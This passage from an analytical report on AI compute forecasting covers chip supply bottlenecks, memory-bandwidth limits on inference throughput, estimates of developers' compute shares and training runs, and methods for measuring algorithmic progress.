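| Source of uncertainty | When it matters | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Immediately | About 2% of world sales in a year; about half of China's stock |
| Packaging | Through 2027 | About 15% of sales in 2027 |
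| Advanced wafers | 2027 and 2028 | About 16% of sales in 2027 |
| Power and buildings | 2027 and 2028 | About 20% of running capacity for each quarter of delay |
| Finance | Mostly from 2028, but possibly sooner | A factor of 2 or more in 2030 sales |
| Lithography machines | From late 2028 | A factor of about 2 in 2030 sales |
| Disruption in Taiwan | At any time | Up to about 90% of new supply |

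Export rules mostly change who gets the chips. IFP estimated that the US rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million chips, mostly H200s, to go to China. Making a million new H200s instead of B200s from the same memory would reduce the world total of 33 million H100e by about 0.7 million, but it would increase China's stock, roughly 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, by half.

The main uncertainty in packaging is how far TSMC will exceed its target. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. The highest market estimates for the end of 2027 are 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month, reaching 250,000 instead of 200,000 would raise the year's average capacity by 15%.

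Wafer supply for AI has less room to exceed forecasts. If AI takes 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, taking every remaining wafer from phones and PCs would increase its supply by only 16%. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and opening new factories, but those that start in late 2027 will add output mainly in 2028. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which could help if chip designers move to that process.

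Power and construction problems delay the use of chips more than their production. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. In 2026 some news outlets reported that half of planned US data centers faced delays or cancellation. SemiAnalysis disputed this because its forecast for the North American data centers that large cloud companies build themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. TSMC sent teams to check construction and power at US sites and said the results were good. Both companies have an interest in the boom, but SemiAnalysis has reported delays before others did. Microsoft's late deliveries show that delays do happen, although the $5 billion involved is only 3% of its capex.

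Lithography capacity takes longer to expand. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs time to install them and reach good yields, so an order placed at the end of 2026 would add few chips before late 2028. In October, TSMC described equipment supply as tight. Dean expected wafer limits to slow annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold after 2027. After three years, production would be lower by a factor of 2.3 than if the faster growth had continued.

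Finance has the widest range of ordinary outcomes. If capex grew by 30% a year after 2027 instead of staying flat, it would be twice as high in 2030. A fall in investors' confidence could also cut it well below the flat forecast. These effects interact. A shortage of lithography machines might hardly matter if spending stayed flat, but it would become the main limit if spending boomed.

A blockade, war or major earthquake in Taiwan would outweigh all the others. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, most of it on the island. TSMC has raised its planned US investment to $265 billion, according to Capacity's *TSMC posts record Q2 profit, commits further $100bn to US expansion* (2026), but it doesn't expect to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona until shortly before 2029. Until then, most dies made in Arizona will still have to be packaged elsewhere. Supply-chain data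 can't show how likely a disruption is. If one stopped 90% of new supply throughout 2027, the world would end the year with about 60 million H100e, half of what it would otherwise have.

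## From hardware to what AI systems can do

AI companies use their chips to run finished models and to develop new ones. Memory often limits how much they can run, and better algorithms can get more development out of the same chips, so a forecast in H100e doesn't predict very well how much of either they can do.

### The speed limit for one user

A language model reads its parameters from memory for every token it writes, which puts a ceiling on its speed:

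tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 100 billion parameters of half a byte each takes up 50 GB, which a chip must read from memory for every token it generates. A chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's B200 or B300, can therefore generate at most 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic units are.

Engineers have several ways to raise this ceiling. They can split the model across more chips, which combines their bandwidth but adds a delay whenever the chips exchange results. They can also design the model to use only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token, or 16 GB at half a byte each.

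A third method, speculative decoding, uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the guesses in one read of its parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the gain at about threefold for the writing stage. With this method, the formula gives the maximum number of reads per second, and each read can yield several tokens.

### Batches and long contexts

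Batching lets the chip read the parameters once for many users, but it must also read each user's KV cache, the stored results of processing the conversation so far. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so 1 GB holds roughly 29,000 tokens.

If each user of the 50 GB model has a 1 GB cache, the 8 TB/s chip can do the following at best:

| Users | Memory needed | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
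|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 157 | 157 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 80 | 4,000 |
| 130 | 180 GB | 44 | 5,800 |
| 200 | 250 GB | 32 | 6,400 |

The B200 runs out of memory at 130 users. The B300 has room for 200, but its bandwidth is the same, so the extra users raise total output by only 11% and each user's text arrives more slowly.

According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 runs Llama 70B at up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the H100. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 43% higher, so larger batches probably account for much of the rest of the speedup. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB for caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200.

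Measurements on newer hardware show how much each user's speed falls as a system handles more requests at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results from the benchmark organization MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With five simultaneous requests, each user got 160.9 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to 48,929, but each user got only 31.9. At the higher load, one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds at the lower load.

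Arithmetic becomes the limit when users send long prompts, because the chips can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel with one read of the parameters. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 B200s, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Processing the prompt and writing the answer can overlap, so the time for a batch of B users is roughly:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory)

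Arithmetic and memory traffic take equal time at about 869 users. Beyond that, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without raising total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users because the arithmetic grows faster than the memory traffic.

AI agents have long contexts, but they don't need to process them from scratch at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which more than 95% of the context is already in the cache. Skipping most of the prompt processing shifts the bottleneck back toward memory. At a million tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 GB per session, so a rack of B200s has room for roughly 370 sessions and a rack of B300s for about 580.

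### What drives the Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, measures memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic, and scores each chip relative to Nvidia's GB300 instead of the H100. Li found yearly growth of 4.6-fold in agent capacity and 2.6-fold in 8-bit computing power. If both figures describe the installed stock, the chips added that year provided 3.6 times the existing agent capacity but 1.6 times the existing computing power, so they must have been 2.25 times as good for agents, per H100e, as the chips already there.

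More bandwidth per chip can't explain this by itself. A B300 has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it has 3.2 TB/s per H100e, compared with 3.35 TB/s for an H100 and 4.8 TB/s for an H200.

The links between chips are a better candidate. Nvidia's usual Hopper server joins eight GPUs with fast links, while a Blackwell rack joins 72. A group of linked chips needs only one copy of the model, so a larger group has more memory left for users.

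A rough test is to count how many 128,000-token conversations each system could serve at 35 tokens per second or more. Each conversation needs about 4.5 GB of cache. The table shows this count divided by the system's H100e. The count is based on published memory capacity and bandwidth and leaves out limits from arithmetic speed.

| Linked system | Conversations per H100e, 0.5 TB model | Conversations per H100e, 1 TB model |
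|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 4 | Model does not fit |
| 8 H200s | 17 | 3 |
| 72 B200s | 16 | 15 |
| 72 B300s | 20 | 19 |
| 72 Rubins | 7 | 7 |

The B300 rack is only slightly better than the H200 server for the smaller model, but about seven times better for the larger one, because a single copy of the larger model fills most of the H200 server's memory. Operators can spread a large model over several Hopper servers, but the slower links between servers add delay.

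New B300s can serve about 1.5 times as many conversations per H100e as the average Nvidia chip sold through October 2025 with the smaller model, and 1.8 times as many with the larger. Links and memory can therefore explain much of the required factor of 2.25, but probably not all of it. Blackwell can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper can't do and H100e doesn't include. The index may reflect this, and an even larger model would increase the B300s' advantage.

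Rubin could reverse the pattern, because it improves on the B300 more in 8-bit arithmetic than in bandwidth and adds no memory capacity. Seven against 20 overstates its disadvantage, since the Rubin rack in the table would write about 67 tokens per second for each user, but its total output per H100e is still about 30% lower than the B300's. A forecast that agent capacity will keep growing faster than H100e would extend a gain that came largely from replacing Hopper with Blackwell.

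### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI's May 2026 study estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce. It covered 1.9 million B200s and 1.5 million B300s, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6.

The theoretical model overestimated speeds in real tests by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI corrected it with 111 test runs of a closely related model, which suggested that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for delays in the links between chips. For a rack of B200s with 8,000-token prompts, the correction reduced the estimate from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

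| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all Blackwells |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Against this, Epoch AI put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. It expected supply to grow 3.4-fold, in line with computing power. (It put growth in total bandwidth at 4.1-fold, but reasoned that the slower of the two would set the pace in the long run.)

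If supply starts at 20 billion and demand at 4 billion, demand catches up in about a year and a half. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, as the newer index suggests for agents, demand catches up in about two years. The growth rate of supply therefore matters less than the demand estimate, which is much less well supported.

The high end of the demand range comes from reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI converted this into 25 million output tokens per engineer per day at Kimi's prices, then applied that figure to the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily. A spending cap at one of the world's richest companies is a poor estimate of what the average programmer would buy. The same method applied to usage at Meta gives only about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

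The tenfold growth rate has a different problem. It comes from tokens that Google and other providers processed, so supply must have kept up. Providers can keep up by using smaller models, more efficient software or chips that previously did other work. The comparison with 3.4-fold growth is valid only if model size stays fixed, and nobody outside the companies knows how the average size has changed.

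The figure for long prompts is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas agents reuse most of their context. So the numbers don't prove that demand for agents already exceeded supply at the end of 2025. Anthropic's reduction of users' quotas at peak hours and the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 are better evidence of a shortage. A shortage wouldn't necessarily take AI away from ordinary users, since smaller models keep catching up with what larger ones could do a year earlier.

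### One developer's share

World totals don't show what any one company can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025 across research, training and serving users. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
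|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% (6–11%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% (5–13%) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% (4–9%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% (3–8%) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% (3–4%) |

Together the five used about 31%. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI has to guess how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers.

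The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the model converts power into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server draws. A Hopper chip (H100 or H200) takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, while a Blackwell chip (GB200) takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents. A gigawatt of Blackwells therefore has about 75% more computing power than a gigawatt of Hoppers, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix.

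Epoch AI's second method for estimating OpenAI's computing power divides OpenAI's spending on cloud computing by the hourly price of a GPU. It gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, very close to the first method's estimate, but 506,000 instead of 384,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

The Anthropic figure is less certain. Its main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that one Amazon campus built for Anthropic had 470,000 H100e, which makes a total above 1 million plausible.

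The explorer doesn't cover memory, but the model's chip mix allows a rough estimate for OpenAI. The mix implies about 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells, with 150 to 190 million GB of HBM and a combined bandwidth of about 6 million TB/s. The capacity range reflects uncertainty about how many of the Blackwells were B300s.

A forecast of a developer's computing power combines the error in the forecast of the world total with the error in the developer's projected share. If the world reaches 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and OpenAI keeps its 9% share, OpenAI will have 4.6 million. If its computing power instead quadruples again, it will have 7 million, or 13%. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so assuming a constant share is probably wrong for both.

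### How little of it a training run may use

Many forecasts also assume that a developer with more chips will train its next model with correspondingly more computing power, but figures Anthropic published in December 2026 cast doubt on this. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

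An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would use the whole fleet for 100 days would have overestimated the size of a 10²⁶-operation run by a factor of 40.

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

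training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Neither number on the right is public for most leading models, so estimators infer them from prices, speeds and likely hardware. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, described how he was revising his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
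|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

In this method, the number of training tokens is proportional to the number of parameters, so an error in model size affects the estimate twice. Nesov also assumed that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, but now thinks the slower 16-bit arithmetic is more likely.

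Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models, and as Nesov points out, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Other developers may also train differently. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but it doesn't have their data.

A forecast that predicts capability from training compute now needs a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, and errors in estimating compute can distort that estimate too. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train a strong new model, they will underestimate how much its algorithms contributed.

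### Measuring progress in algorithms

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put models on a common scale, since few models have taken all the same tests. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model's C on the same scale, even if two models share no benchmark. Algorithmic efficiency is then measured by how much less training compute later models need to reach the same C, and the estimated gain is about sixfold a year.

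At that rate, a fourfold error in a model's training compute equals about nine months of algorithmic progress. The error matters more if it changes over time. Suppose outsiders estimated training compute correctly for 2024 models but overestimated it fourfold for 2026 models. The true gain from algorithmic progress over those two years would be 144-fold instead of 36-fold, or 12-fold a year instead of sixfold. If they overestimated both years equally, the growth rate would be unaffected.

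OpenAI's pretraining loss is evidence that doesn't depend on outside compute estimates. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

The evaluation organization METR analyzed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

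More chips alone are an unlikely explanation. The usual scaling law is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvement should get smaller. A sevenfold acceleration would have to come from a sudden jump in training compute, better algorithms or data, or a measurement problem.

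A compute-based forecast fits the years before 2026 no better. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Only some of the 13 models came after the break, and OpenAI says the sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could have distorted the earlier slope, and therefore the ratio, but it happened too early to create a break in 2026.

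Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is large compared with the five points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best when it set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in November 2026.

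The capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a better pretraining loss may gain less from thinking at length, so its final score rises less than its loss suggests. If the hypothesis is right, capability depends partly on how much text a model can practically generate, and the forecast would again have to account for memory bandwidth.

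### Chips as an input to research

Hardware still matters to future models because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and the tests need chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

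Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. It spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this is weak evidence about research, because Anthropic was also serving far more users. AI agents now do some of the research work too, and they run on the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month.

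Some algorithms work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how this can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If last year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would make them 2.5 times as efficient. The difference between the two estimates comes from having more compute. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, because compute grows little in that time.

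It is an open question how much a slowdown in chip supply would slow algorithmic progress, and the answer makes a large difference. Suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency sixfold, and compute growth then falls to twofold, half the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, efficiency still grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. If algorithmic progress slows in full proportion to compute growth, efficiency grows about 2.4-fold a year, or only about 15-fold in three years. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how much compute their experiments use and by testing new algorithms at the previous year's scale.
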